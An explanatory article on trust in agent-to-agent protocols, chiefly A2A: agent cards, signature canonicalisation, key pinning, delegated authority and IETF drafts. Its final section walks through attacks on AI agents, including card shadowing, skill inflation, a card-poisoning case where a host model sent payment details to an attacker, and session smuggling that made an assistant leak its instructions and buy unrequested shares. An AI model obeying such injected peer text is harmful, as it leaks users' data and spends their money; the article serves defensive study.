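# Trust between AI agents: registries, version downgrade attacks, gateways and conformance tests in agent-to-agent protocols

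## How AI agents find and message one another

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and messaging other programs. An agent-to-agent protocol is a set of rules that agents, usually controlled by different organisations, use to find one another, exchange messages and hand over work. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google released in April 2025. Before A2A, developers had to write custom code for each new pairing of agents from different frameworks, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

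A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The client, meaning the agent that asks for work, sees the other agent's description of itself, its messages, the progress of the task and the result, but not its model, instructions, tools or memory. This lets companies offer an agent's services without revealing how it works. However, a client has to decide whether to rely on a peer (the other agent in an exchange, usually run by someone else) using only evidence from outside it.

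A2A is easy to confuse with MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools and data rather than to other agents. A travel-booking agent might use MCP to look up an employee's calendar and A2A to ask a hotel chain's agent to arrange the stay. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at Eon, a cloud data platform, explain that they use both and distinguish them by which side interprets the data. An MCP server returns rows from a database for the caller to interpret, while an A2A peer chooses which tables to join and which measure to use, then returns its conclusion. An agent that accepts a task over A2A will commonly call MCP servers to carry it out.

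### Origins and adoption

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 technology partners and handed it over that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). The project froze version 1.0, its first stable specification, on 12 March 2026. On 17 August it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. By November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate.

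Version 1.0 differs substantially from earlier versions. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) judged almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, to be wrong "at the field level". Older software cannot read the new messages directly, so how quickly operators upgrade affects security as well as convenience.

The Linux Foundation's April 2026 press release, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, reported that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol, up from about 50 a year earlier. It also reported 22,000 stars (developers' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and SDKs, the libraries that implement a protocol for developers, in five programming languages. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms. By August the project had roughly 25,000 stars and a sixth SDK, but the count of organisations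 was still "over 150". That count comes from the project's own host, and it can include organisations that support the standard without running any agents on it.

Evidence about actual use is patchier. The JavaScript SDK reached version 1.0 only on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification. MuleSoft's connector, which links business applications to A2A agents, moved from 0.3 to 1.0 on 3 August, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026). Eon was still running 0.3 in production in late August. Corti's *What is the A2A Protocol* describes a commercial interface that also implements 0.3. Rijo's article of November 2026 reports that 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A, a much lower figure than the Linux Foundation's, though 22 firms are too few to generalise from. Overall, A2A seems to have wide backing, and versions 0.3 and 1.0 both appear to be in use.

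Other agent protocols have names that are easy to confuse. ANP, the Agent Network Protocol, is a separate open-source project in which agents identify themselves with decentralised identifiers, a web standard for identity documents that hold public keys. ACP can stand for at least four protocols. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol competed directly with A2A until it merged into A2A in August 2025. The Agent Client Protocol, from the editor maker Zed, connects code editors to coding agents. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, handles purchases. The Agent Connect Protocol came from AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started. In papers that discuss ACP alongside MCP, A2A and ANP, the abbreviation nearly always refers to IBM's protocol, as it does here.

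### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a company's AI travel agent needs a hotel room in Lisbon, and a chain called Harbour Hotels runs a booking agent. The travel agent first has to find the booking agent. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, uses "agent discovery" to mean both finding the right agent or tool and learning enough about it to interact with it.

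In A2A the usual method is to fetch one file from a fixed place on the organisation's website, here `https://harbour.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows two other routes, a registry (a directory of agents) or an address that someone has configured in advance. In all three cases the client ends up with an agent card, a file in the text format JSON in which the agent states what it does and how to reach it. A simplified one looks like this:

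```json
{
  "name": "Harbour Hotels Booking Agent",
  "description": "Finds and books rooms in Harbour Hotels.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://agent.harbour.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0" },
    { "url": "https://agent.harbour.example/old",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "0.3" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
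  "securitySchemes": {
    "partnerLogin": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "book-room", "name": "Book a room",
      "description": "Books a room for given dates and a price limit.",
      "tags": ["hotel", "booking"],
      "examples": ["Two nights in Lisbon from 14 May"] }
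  ],
  "signatures": [
    { "protected": "eyJhbGciOi...", "signature": "QFdkNLNs..." }
  ]
}
```

An agent describes its own abilities in the `skills` field of its card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a published reference for the card's format, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept", and there is no fixed vocabulary for skills. A language model therefore often has to match tasks to agents by interpreting free text. Eon's system turns each card's skills into a tool description for the model that routes questions, so how an agent describes itself affects how much work it receives.

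`supportedInterfaces` lists the addresses where the agent accepts messages, in order of preference. Each entry pairs a `url` with a `protocolBinding`, the message format used there. The specification has three standard bindings (JSON-RPC, gRPC and plain HTTP with JSON) and requires an agent to offer the same functions through each one it supports. The `url` matters most for security because the client sends everything afterwards to that address, including its credentials.

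`protocolVersion` gives the version of A2A used at that address, while the card's top-level `version` is the booking agent's own release number. One agent can list both a 1.0 and a 0.3 entry, as Harbour's does, so that older clients can still reach it.

The `securitySchemes` field describes how a client can log in, whether by API key, standard HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect or mutual TLS. The `securityRequirements` field, which the simplified card omits, specifies which of the declared methods a client must use. The specification's sample card calls this field `security`, but its table of fields calls it `securityRequirements`.

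The `signatures` field holds digital signatures over the rest of the card. This field and the security fields are optional, so a card can satisfy the standard with no signature or login method. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists the required fields as the name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, input and output formats, and skills.

Once it has the card, the travel agent goes down the list of interfaces and picks the first one it can use. It supports version 1.0 over HTTP with JSON, so it picks the first entry. A client that found no usable entry would have to stop.

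Next the travel agent authenticates. Under the specification, it obtains credentials "out-of-band", meaning outside A2A. For instance, the travel company might have registered with Harbour Hotels and received access to its login server. So even agents that discover each other automatically can depend on an arrangement that people made earlier. The travel agent attaches its credential to every request, along with a header that names the protocol version. Once logged in, it may also be able to fetch an extended card with skills that the public card leaves out.

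The travel agent then sends a message asking for two nights in Lisbon from 14 May at no more than 150 euros a night. A message consists of parts, each holding text, a file, a link or structured data. The booking agent can answer a simple question with a message. For longer work, it creates a task, which is a record with an identifier and a state that changes as the work proceeds.

A task begins as submitted or working. It can pause if the booking agent needs further authorisation or more information, such as the traveller's name. The travel agent supplies missing information in a new message that carries the task's identifier. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and the booking agent must then refuse further messages to it. By default, the travel agent's call stays open until the task ends or pauses. For slow jobs, the travel agent can ask for an immediate reply and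 then check back at intervals, hold open a stream of updates, or register a web address to which the booking agent sends notifications.

The booking agent returns the result as an artifact, in this case a JSON document with a booking reference. The travel agent now has a task marked completed and a plausible confirmation, but both come from the booking agent. Nothing in the exchange proves that a room exists, so a careful operator would check the booking independently.

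### TLS, signatures and tokens

The exchange relies on three standard web security mechanisms. The first is TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" addresses. When the travel agent connects, the server presents a certificate in which a certificate authority (an organisation the client's software already trusts) vouches that a particular public key belongs to `agent.harbour.example`. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides encrypt what follows. The client can now be confident that it has reached whoever controls that domain name, and that nobody along the network path can read or change the traffic.

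A valid certificate doesn't tell the client agent whether Harbour Hotels is honest, or whether the domain belongs to the hotel chain the client meant to reach. A fraudster who registers a similar name can get a valid certificate for it. The A2A Protocol specification requires encryption in production but only recommends that clients check the server's certificate, and a client that skips the check has an encrypted connection to an unknown party. TLS also protects only one connection at a time, so an intermediary that ends one connection and opens another can read every message it passes along.

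A digital signature lets a recipient detect changes to a document's signed content, however the document arrived. The signer uses a private key to compute a short value from that content, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check that the value matches. This helps when a card reaches the client through a directory or a stored copy, where TLS authenticates only the server that delivered it. The check shows which key signed the card, but the client still has to find out whose key it is.

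An access token lets the server recognise the client, the reverse of what an ordinary TLS certificate does. A login server issues the token, often with an expiry time and a limited set of permissions, and the client includes it in each request. Most are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use, so if a client sends one to the wrong address, the recipient can use it too. Mutual TLS avoids this by having the client also prove that it holds a private key. The server must authenticate every request and then apply its own policy about what the client may do.

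A token may identify the calling software but not the person who asked the question, and A2A has no dedicated field for that person's identity. To get around this, Eon's engineers put the user's identity in the conversation identifier, which works because they run both ends of the connection.

### Text that a model reads, and the attacker to assume

None of these mechanisms checks what a message means, which matters more for agents than for ordinary software. A conventional booking program that requests a price takes the number it receives and compares it with the budget, or reports an error if it receives a paragraph of English instead. A language model processes the peer's reply as text, alongside its operator's instructions, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. If the reply contains a room price followed by a request to forward the traveller's passport details, the model may forward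 them. Text from an outside source that a language model treats as an instruction is called prompt injection. TLS will deliver such text intact, and a valid token or signature can accompany it.

An agent is exposed before the first message, because the card's descriptions and example requests may be in the model's input when it chooses a peer. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare advises developers to treat the card as untrusted input for this reason and because the card alone determines where the client sends its work.

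How well a defence works depends on what the attacker can do. The attacker assumed throughout may run its own peer with a valid card, or alter a card that nothing protects, for instance on a hacked web server or in a directory's copy. It may also operate an intermediary that relays messages, or take over an agent that a directory has already checked and listed. An agent taken over this way keeps its name, its domain and often its keys. The attacker cannot break sound cryptography, so it cannot forge a signature without the private key or read a properly checked TLS connection between two other parties. Software that skips the signature or TLS check loses the protection that check provides.

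## What it means to trust another agent, and what a signed card proves

When an operator says that the travel agent "trusts" Harbour's booking agent, they could mean any of five things: the booking agent's card is unaltered, a known party published the card, the running program is the one the card describes, the booking agent is allowed to do this task for this user, or it will behave well. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any one can be false while the other four are true.

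| Claim | Evidence that could support it | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The card is unaltered | A valid signature over the card's content | A directory rewrites Harbour's skill descriptions to suit its search page, though the client still reaches the genuine agent |
| A known party published the card | A key that the client has already tied to that party | An honest reseller signs a card of its own under Harbour's name |
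| The running program is the one described | An identity that the hosting platform gives the program, plus a record of the build | Harbour switches to a contractor's software and leaves the old card in place |
| The peer may do this task for this user | A limited, current grant that names the user and the task | The traveller's employer lets her search but not book, and the agent books the room she asked for |
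| The peer will behave well | Past conduct, audits, contracts and checks on results | Harbour's own agent always picks the dearest room within the price limit |

A signature on the card can support claims about who published it and whether it has been altered, but it is little help in judging the program, its permissions or its conduct.

### How A2A signs a card

A digital signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but the same JSON data can be written in many ways. According to the code notes in *car-a2a 0.6.0*, Common Agent Runtime's software bridge to A2A, Rust and Python libraries can put a card's fields in different orders. A signature made over one version would then fail on the other, although both contain the same data.

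A2A therefore requires both sides to canonicalise the card, which means rewriting it in one agreed form. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785) sorts the fields by name, writes numbers and text in a standard way, and removes unnecessary spaces. The signature follows the JSON Web Signature standard (RFC 7515). Cards have had a `signatures` field since version 0.3, but according to Ghumare, version 1.0 settled how to produce and check a signature.

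Under the A2A Protocol specification, Harbour would sign its card like this:

1. Take the card without its `signatures` field, because a signature cannot cover itself.
2. Remove fields that hold only default values, with some exceptions.
3. Canonicalise the rest. The result is the payload.
4. Write a protected header that names the signing algorithm (`alg`) and the key (`kid`, the key identifier). The header can also give the web address of a file of public keys (`jku`).
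5. Encode the header and the payload as base64url text, join them with a full stop, and sign the result with the private key.
6. Add the encoded header and the signature to the card.

To verify the card, a client finds the public key that matches `kid`, repeats the first three steps on the card it received, and checks the signature against the header and the payload.

A shortened version of Harbour's card shows the effect. Suppose Harbour publishes and signs these fields:

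```json
{
  "name": "Harbour Hotels Booking Agent",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://agent.harbour.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ]
}
```

A directory keeps a copy with `version` at the top and `url` at the end of its entry. Both versions canonicalise to the same line:

```
{"name":"Harbour Hotels Booking Agent","supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"HTTP+JSON","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"https://agent.harbour.example/a2a"}],"version":"2.3.0"}
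```

Harbour's signature is therefore valid for the directory's copy too. If an attacker breaks into the directory and changes the address to `https://agent.harbour-rooms.example/a2a`, the canonical line changes and the signature no longer matches. Ghumare reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls this attack shadowing, in which the attacker imitates a trusted card and alters only the endpoint. Canonicalisation also keeps list items in their original order, so an attacker cannot move a less preferred interface to the top without breaking the signature.

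Default values are easy to mishandle. If Harbour explicitly wrote `"streaming": false`, the specification requires that field to stay in the payload, while an empty list of extensions must be removed. But the specification's step-by-step instructions for signing and verifying mention only removing properties with default values. A developer who followed them literally would drop `"streaming": false`, compute a different payload and reject a genuine card. This mistake doesn't let forged cards through, but an operator who sees genuine cards fail may be tempted to turn off the check.

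A card also has to be signed after its contents are final. *Card Signing*, a guide for the open-source agent framework AG2, explains that AG2's server fills in some capability fields automatically. If the server needs to change one of those fields after a developer has signed the card, AG2 will not start, because the change would break the signature.

A valid signature does not prove that a card is current or that its contents are true and safe. None of the header fields that A2A lists records when Harbour signed the card, so an attacker who cannot forge a signature may still be able to serve an old card, which will verify for as long as the client accepts the key. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) also points out that a card will verify even if the publisher itself put false claims or malicious instructions in it.

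### Finding a key that belongs to the right party

The specification lets a client get the public key from the address in `jku` or from a store of keys it already trusts. The choice matters a great deal. Harbour's header might read:

```json
{"alg":"ES256","typ":"JOSE","kid":"key-1","jku":"https://harbour.example/jwks.json"}
```

If the client follows `jku` wherever it points, the check is circular, because the card supplies the key that verifies the card. An attacker can change the endpoint in Harbour's card, sign the altered card with a new key, and point `jku` to a file on the attacker's own server. Every verification step then succeeds. The specification recommends fetching keys over HTTPS, but that doesn't help, since the attacker can get a valid certificate for its own domain. The client learns only that whoever signed the card controls the key.

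The client can break the circle by pinning the key, or storing it in advance and accepting no other. In AG2, the client's developer supplies a function that receives `kid` and `jku` and returns a key. The sample function ignores both values and returns a public key that the developer already has. If the client pinned several keys, it would use `kid` only to choose among them. Pinning need not add much work between business partners. The travel company already had to register with Harbour to get login credentials, and it could have collected the public key then.

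Pinning makes it harder to change keys, because a client that has only the old key will reject a card signed with the new one. A2A allows several signatures on a card for this reason. Harbour can sign with both keys for a while, and AG2's check passes if at least one signature is valid. But a thief who has the old key can then keep using it until clients stop accepting it. A client that stores the first key it sees doesn't need to be given one in advance, but it has no protection if an attacker is present at first contact.

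A looser rule is to follow `jku` only when it points to a domain the client already associates with Harbour. The check then depends on control of that domain, as TLS does, so an intruder who took over the web server could replace both the card and the key file. The signature therefore adds protection mainly for copies of the card held elsewhere.

Keys can also come through a separate channel. In Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof*, a domain's owner publishes the agent's public key in DNS, the internet's system for looking up domain names. The client sends the endpoint a fresh random value, and the endpoint signs it to prove that it holds the matching private key. A card signature cannot prove this, because anyone can copy a signed card. In the basic version, however, a stranger could list Harbour's endpoint and key under the stranger's own domain, and Harbour's server would pass the test.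 An additional profile prevents this by having the client name the domain it looked up, so that the endpoint can confirm that it serves that domain.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a registry that publishes DNS records and two cards for an agent when the agent registers its key. The registry also adds evidence of the registration to a transparency log, a public record to which entries can only be added. A client can compare these sources, but they are not fully independent because the same registry publishes all of them. If the registry published the same false information in each one, the comparison would succeed, and the deception would be discovered only if someone noticed the false entry in the log. A registry is therefore a useful source of keys only for clients that have their own reason to trust it.

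Even the right key identifies only whoever controls it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), A2A has no way to attach obligations or enforcement rights to the legal person behind a peer. To find out which company will refund a failed booking, the travel company needs a contract or a check of company records.

### Clients that accept unsigned cards

Signatures are optional in A2A, and the specification only recommends that clients verify at least one before they trust a card. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the recommendation as verifying signatures "when present". An attacker can easily defeat a client that checks signatures only when they are present by changing the endpoint and deleting the `signatures` field, so that the client has nothing to check. Deleting a signature to weaken a connection is closely related to a version downgrade attack.

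For this reason, once a developer turns on verification in AG2, the client rejects every unsigned card. It checks cards it fetches, cards from a registry or a stored copy, and the extended card that some agents show after login. The extended card is easy to overlook, but it replaces the public card and could direct the client to a different address.

AG2 also makes the client list the signing algorithms it will accept, because the card names its own algorithm and an attacker could change it. In one well-known attack, the attacker switches the header from a public-key algorithm to one based on a shared secret, then signs the card using the public key as the secret, and poorly written software accepts the signature.

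Strict checking is limiting while many agents remain unsigned, because under that AG2 configuration a connection fails unless the server has signed its card. A client could instead keep a rule for each peer. If it has recorded that Harbour signs its cards, it should refuse an unsigned card from Harbour, even if it still accepts unsigned cards from agents that handle nothing sensitive. The client has to store the rule itself, because an attacker can edit anything in an unsigned card.

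### From the card to the running program

Even with a valid signature and a pinned key, an agent card does not show which program answers at the endpoint. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (13 May 2026) compares agent cards to business cards, on which anyone can claim to be a doctor. Similarly, a malicious program in a shared computing cluster could publish a card that identifies it as the payment processor.

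Red Hat binds each card to a workload, a particular running program and the environment around it. The work is part of Kagenti, a tool for managing agents on Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. It uses SPIFFE, a framework for giving workloads identities that other programs can verify, and SPIRE, which issues those identities. Harbour's booking agent might have the identity `spiffe://harbour.example/ns/bookings/sa/booking-agent`. It identifies the organisation's trust domain, a section of the cluster and the service account under which the program runs.

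When the agent is deployed, a helper program gets a certificate for this identity from SPIRE, signs the card with the matching private key, and puts the certificate chain in the `x5c` field of the signature's header. Kagenti then checks that the chain leads back to an authority it already trusts, and compares the identity in the certificate with the one approved for that card. The card carries the public key used to check its own signature, but an attacker can't just attach a different key and chain, because that chain won't lead to an authority Kagenti already trusts.

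The operator's settings determine how Kagenti responds to a mismatch. In audit mode, it records a warning and continues to trust the card for discovery. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and, if network enforcement is on, isolates the workload. Audit mode makes adoption easier, but it wouldn't stop an impostor.

The binding has limits even in strict mode. The identity belongs to a service account, so another program running under the same account could pass verification. Red Hat also notes that if an attacker alters the card in the build pipeline, the automated system that prepares software for release, the genuine workload will sign and serve the altered card. Red Hat is exploring the use of Sigstore, a software signing system, to record which pipeline produced a card. An attacker would then have to compromise both the pipeline and the running identity. Red Hat describes all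 this as technology under development, not a supported product.

As an outsider, the travel agent would also need to hold the trust anchor for Harbour's SPIRE system and know how to use `x5c`, which A2A's list of header fields leaves out. Even then, the check would show only that an approved account serves the card. Harbour could still change the agent's hidden model or instructions without changing its card or its workload identity.

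*InterSAGE*, a protocol proposal from August 2026, includes more of this in the agent's identity by binding together its developer, code package and operator. Such a record could reveal the switch to a contractor's software. The proposal also has the agent sign traces of its execution with a private key held by the operating system kernel. The client still has to rely on whoever controls the machine that holds the key.

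### Acting for a user across several agents

Permission depends on the user as well as the peer, and the user's identity can be lost as work passes from agent to agent. The traveller instructs the travel agent, which calls Harbour's booking agent, which might call a payment agent. Each agent can authenticate its immediate caller, but that doesn't establish whose money the payment agent may spend.

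Eon's engineers ran into this problem in production, according to their report for the Agentic AI Foundation. At Eon, the meaning of "active customer" can differ by team and region, so the right answer depends on who is asking. Without the user's identity, a remote agent would answer on behalf of a general service account. Conversation identifiers carry this identity in the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The remote agent extracts the user from the identifier and reads the data catalogue with that user's token, so the user's normal restrictions apply.

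Eon runs both ends, but between parties that don't know each other, a name in a conversation identifier is only text the caller supplied. If Harbour accepted it as proof of identity, any client could insert another traveller's name. A2A 1.0 advises clients against sending their own identifiers unless they understand how the server will process them. MuleSoft's broker, an intermediary between agents, uses a safer source for its conversational memory: it takes the user's identity from the login at its entrance and requires the same authenticated caller on every request in the conversation.

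Passing the user's token along the chain would solve the identification problem, but every agent that received the token could use it. A2A instead lets an agent ask for permission during a task. Suppose Harbour's agent needs approval to charge the traveller's card. It changes the task's state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs. The travel agent can obtain the approval, refuse the request, or pass it up to whoever gave it the task. The A2A Protocol specification recommends sending the resulting credential directly to the agent that asked for it, over a secure channel outside the chain. If two parties agree to send credentials through the chain, it recommends binding each one to the agent that requested it, so that the others cannot use it, and encrypting sensitive ones. The state change grants nothing by itself, and Ghumare adds that an agent must not assume that a credential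 obtained at one pause covers later messages in the same task.

It is still hard to tie a grant to one task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (25 August 2026) distinguishes standing authority, such as a rule that Harbour's agent may use the payment service, from task-bound authority, such as permission to charge this traveller once, up to 300 euros, for two nights in Lisbon. AGNTCY's access controls enforce standing authority today, but task-bound authority is still in development. Tying a grant to a task is hard partly because an A2A task has no field that declares its purpose. A policy engine can identify which tool an agent is calling, but not whether the call serves the job the user approved.

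When one agent does delegate to another, the usual safety rule is that authority may narrow but never widen. If S₀ is the set of actions the traveller authorised, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the sets that successive agents receive, then each set must be contained in the one before it:

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ

For example, the traveller may allow her travel agent to search and to book rooms at up to 150 euros a night. The travel agent can then give Harbour's agent permission to book one room in Lisbon within that limit, but it cannot raise the limit to 200 euros or add permission to read her calendar, which she never gave it. If every step obeys the rule, the last agent cannot have more authority than the traveller granted. One unchecked step breaks that guarantee, so the party at the end has to verify the whole chain or rely on an issuer that has done so.

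The rule must also cover permissions that an agent holds in its own right. Harbour's agent may be able to read every guest's booking because it serves them all. If it uses that access for a traveller who asks about someone else's stay, it becomes a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own authority. The service that holds the bookings should therefore check the identities of the agent and the traveller, and allow only what both are entitled to do.

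### Proposals at the IETF

The three Internet-Drafts below would turn parts of this into common rules. An Internet-Draft is a working document, valid for at most six months, and publishing one doesn't make it a standard or mean that the IETF endorses it.

The broadest is *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), an informational draft from March 2026 whose first version expired on 16 September. It would require credentials to show separately which agent is acting and for whom. A signature would protect each step of a delegation chain, so that Harbour could see every agent between itself and the traveller. At the boundary between organisations, the caller would exchange its token for a new one that is limited in scope and valid only in the destination. The draft recommends credentials that last hours or days and requires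 a way to revoke them early. But it doesn't choose formats, and it lets each deployment decide how to represent delegation chains, so two organisations could both follow it and still be unable to read each other's chains.

*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), an individual, informational draft from September 2026 that expires on 8 March 2027, describes a more specific scheme for agents that create other agents. A certificate authority approves a template for each agent, which states its maximum permissions, its lifetime and which child agents it may create. In the draft's example, a parent may read and write data for up to an hour, while its child may only read data and lasts 15 minutes. The authority issues both certificates. The draft forbids agents from issuing certificates because a parent could then create children with unchecked permissions,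 and every signature would still be valid.

Trujillo attributes the narrowing rule to OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a standard for swapping one token for another. This reading is generous, because RFC 8693 leaves the new token's permissions to the policy of the server that issues it. The draft would make narrowing compulsory, but its chain records which agent created which. In A2A, the travel agent normally hands work to a booking agent that Harbour already runs, so there is no parent and child to record. The draft covers work between organisations only where one has signed a grant that lets the other create agents from its templates. It also does not cover how agents behave.

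*OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) does address behaviour. It is an individual draft dated 22 July 2026 that is intended to become a standard and expires on 23 January 2027. An agent would prove its identity by signing a random 32-byte challenge within five minutes, and a registry would record identities and credentials in a transparency log. An agent could also declare its purpose, but no one may use that declaration to decide what the agent is allowed to do. This restriction is sensible because a malicious agent can declare any purpose.

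The agent's identifier looks too short. It contains only the first eight hexadecimal characters of a hash of the agent's public key, which allows about 4.3 billion values. An attacker with ordinary computers could generate keys until one produced the same identifier as Harbour's. With around 77,000 agents, an accidental clash would also be more likely than not. The draft's verification procedure would detect the impostor because it compares the full public key with the registered one, but software that compared only identifiers would not.

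Fane proposes measuring conduct with a trust score between 0 and 1, built from nine factors that the agent may not report about itself. Successful signature checks make up 25 per cent of the score. Uptime, completed actions and the absence of security alerts make up 15 per cent each. Compliance and isolation from other software count for 10 per cent each, the agent's age for 5, consistency with past behaviour for 3 and ratings from people for 2. This score could help a client avoid peers that are unreliable or have known security problems. It would do much less to expose a Harbour agent that always books the most expensive room within the limit. That agent signs correctly, stays online and completes its bookings, so it earns full marks on 55 per cent of the score. Complaints from travellers could lower the total by at most 2 per cent.

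## What an unvetted peer can do

An unvetted peer is an agent that no party trusted by the client has checked. If the travel agent finds a card for a "Lisbon Stay Finder" that nobody has examined, the agent behind it may be excellent, or it may be bad in one of several ways. An identity check catches only one of them.

An impostor claims to be Harbour's booking agent, but someone else runs it. A client that already holds Harbour's key, or knows its domain, can detect this. A compromised peer is Harbour's real agent under an attacker's control, so it passes the same checks. An honest but incompetent peer might read 5 June as 6 May and book the wrong night, which only tests or a check of the booking would reveal. A peer can also be malicious under its own name. Its owner registers a domain, gets a certificate and signs a card, and the identity check correctly confirms who it is.

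*We Have All the Cards* treats the takeover of a legitimate provider as more severe than the creation of a malicious one, because the attacker inherits any approval the provider has earned. Agents can be poor at checking for a takeover. In a case study from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents rejected an email that urged them to distrust their established contacts, but they verified their decision by asking the possibly compromised chat account to confirm that it was genuine, which an attacker in control of the account would also have done.

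### Imitating a trusted card

The simplest attack is shadowing, in which the attacker copies Harbour's card and changes only the endpoint. A client that recognises agents by name, description and skills then sends its task to the attacker. The attacker could pass the request on to Harbour and return a genuine booking, so the traveller would see no sign that anyone had copied her details.

The failure occurs in linking a name to an address. A pinned key or a known domain prevents this, but reading the card more carefully does not. An attacker can replace a Latin letter in the name with a Cyrillic one that looks the same. Software can convert such letters before comparing names, but it can't tell from the text alone that a plausible new address belongs to someone else.

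### Exaggerating skills

A peer can get work through the claims in its own card, without impersonating another agent. For LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a consultant at the security company connected a host agent to four dummy agents on one machine: a text repeater, a weather agent, a currency converter and a rogue whose card claimed that it did everything well and should always come first. He then asked for the value of one pound in dollars. The host's model identified the currency converter as directly relevant in its reasoning, but chose the rogue.

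That was a single run, and the rogue's card combined a boast with an instruction, so it is unclear which swayed the model. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested wording without an instruction. They duplicated the card of an air-ticket agent, changed one feature of the copy, and gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 flight-booking requests. When the copy contained the original description three times, the models chose it over the original 89.6 per cent of the time on average. When two descriptions were similar in length and tone, the models chose the slightly more positive one 84 per cent of the time. Small changes in wording had a large effect, though the study used old models and a single kind of task.

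Some publishers already write agent cards that try to influence the models reading them. *We Have All the Cards* reports a probe of 36.1 million internet domains that found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers labelled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained ordinary marketing text and a request that models make its agent their top recommendation for certain cryptocurrency tasks. The reviewers judged only the text of the cards, so these figures don't show how the agents behave.

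Skill inflation works because the client accepts a candidate's description of itself as evidence of ability. A signature doesn't help, since the exaggerating agent can sign its own card. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a third party sign a statement about each skill, and that clients get that party's key from a trust anchor instead of from the card. This would give the client someone to hold accountable for a false claim, though it wouldn't guarantee how the agent behaves later. An operator can also limit sensitive tasks to peers that have passed admission checks, or rank peers by their past results.

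### Placing instructions in a card

Card text can do more than attract work. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a simulated hotel booking in which a card led the client to give away a user's payment details. The host agent had tools to fetch web pages, send data to web addresses, delegate tasks, list its own tools and run Python code. The attack went as follows:

1. The host downloaded and stored the cards of remote agents before any user made a request. One card's description contained malicious instructions.
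2. A user asked for a hotel room and supplied a name, destination, dates and payment card details.
3. The host put the request, all the stored cards and its list of tools into one prompt, and asked its model to plan the work.
4. The model planned to send the full booking details to the attacker's address first, and then to delegate the booking as usual.
5. The host carried out the plan.

Because the prompt included every stored card, a poisoned card could take effect even if the host gave the job to a different agent. Keysight, which sells a product that simulates this attack, describes one worked example and gives no success rate.

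The host failed in two ways: it mixed a stranger's text with its own instructions, then sent data to an address that had no part in the booking. An operator can guard against the first failure by keeping the free text of cards away from any model that has access to user data and powerful tools. Restricting where the host can send data guards against the second, even if the card's text has misled the model.

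A client can also screen cards before its main model reads them. *We Have All the Cards* tests a filter called SecCard, which checks a card's format, applies fixed rules to its text, and has a separate language model judge its meaning. That model has no tools or memory, so a card that deceives it cannot make it take any action. The researchers made 600 test cases by inserting attacks into copies of real cards. The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97 per cent of these and wrongly flagged one of 60 unaltered cards.

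It did less well on the 310 cards from the internet scan. It caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Results varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 46 per cent of the benign cards, and on a separate set of 260 synthetic attacks, nine models' detection rates ranged from 26 to 92 per cent. None of these tests included an attacker who could keep revising a card until it passed, and such an attacker would probably lower the detection rates.

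### Gaining influence over a conversation

A peer in a conversation can read each reply and adjust its next message, whereas a card's author has to guess how the client's model will respond. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, calls one version of this technique "agent session smuggling". It built two demonstrations with a financial assistant as the client and a malicious research assistant as the remote agent.

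In the first demonstration, a user asked the financial assistant for her investment portfolio and then for a briefing on news about the AI market. The financial assistant delegated the briefing to the research assistant, which asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions before answering. In reply, the financial assistant gradually disclosed the user's earlier conversation, its own instructions and a description of its tools. In the second, the research assistant used its extra messages to make the financial assistant buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. This demonstration assumes the attacker already knows what tools the financial assistant has, which it could learn through the first attack. In both cases the research assistant also delivered the news, and an ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the final answer.

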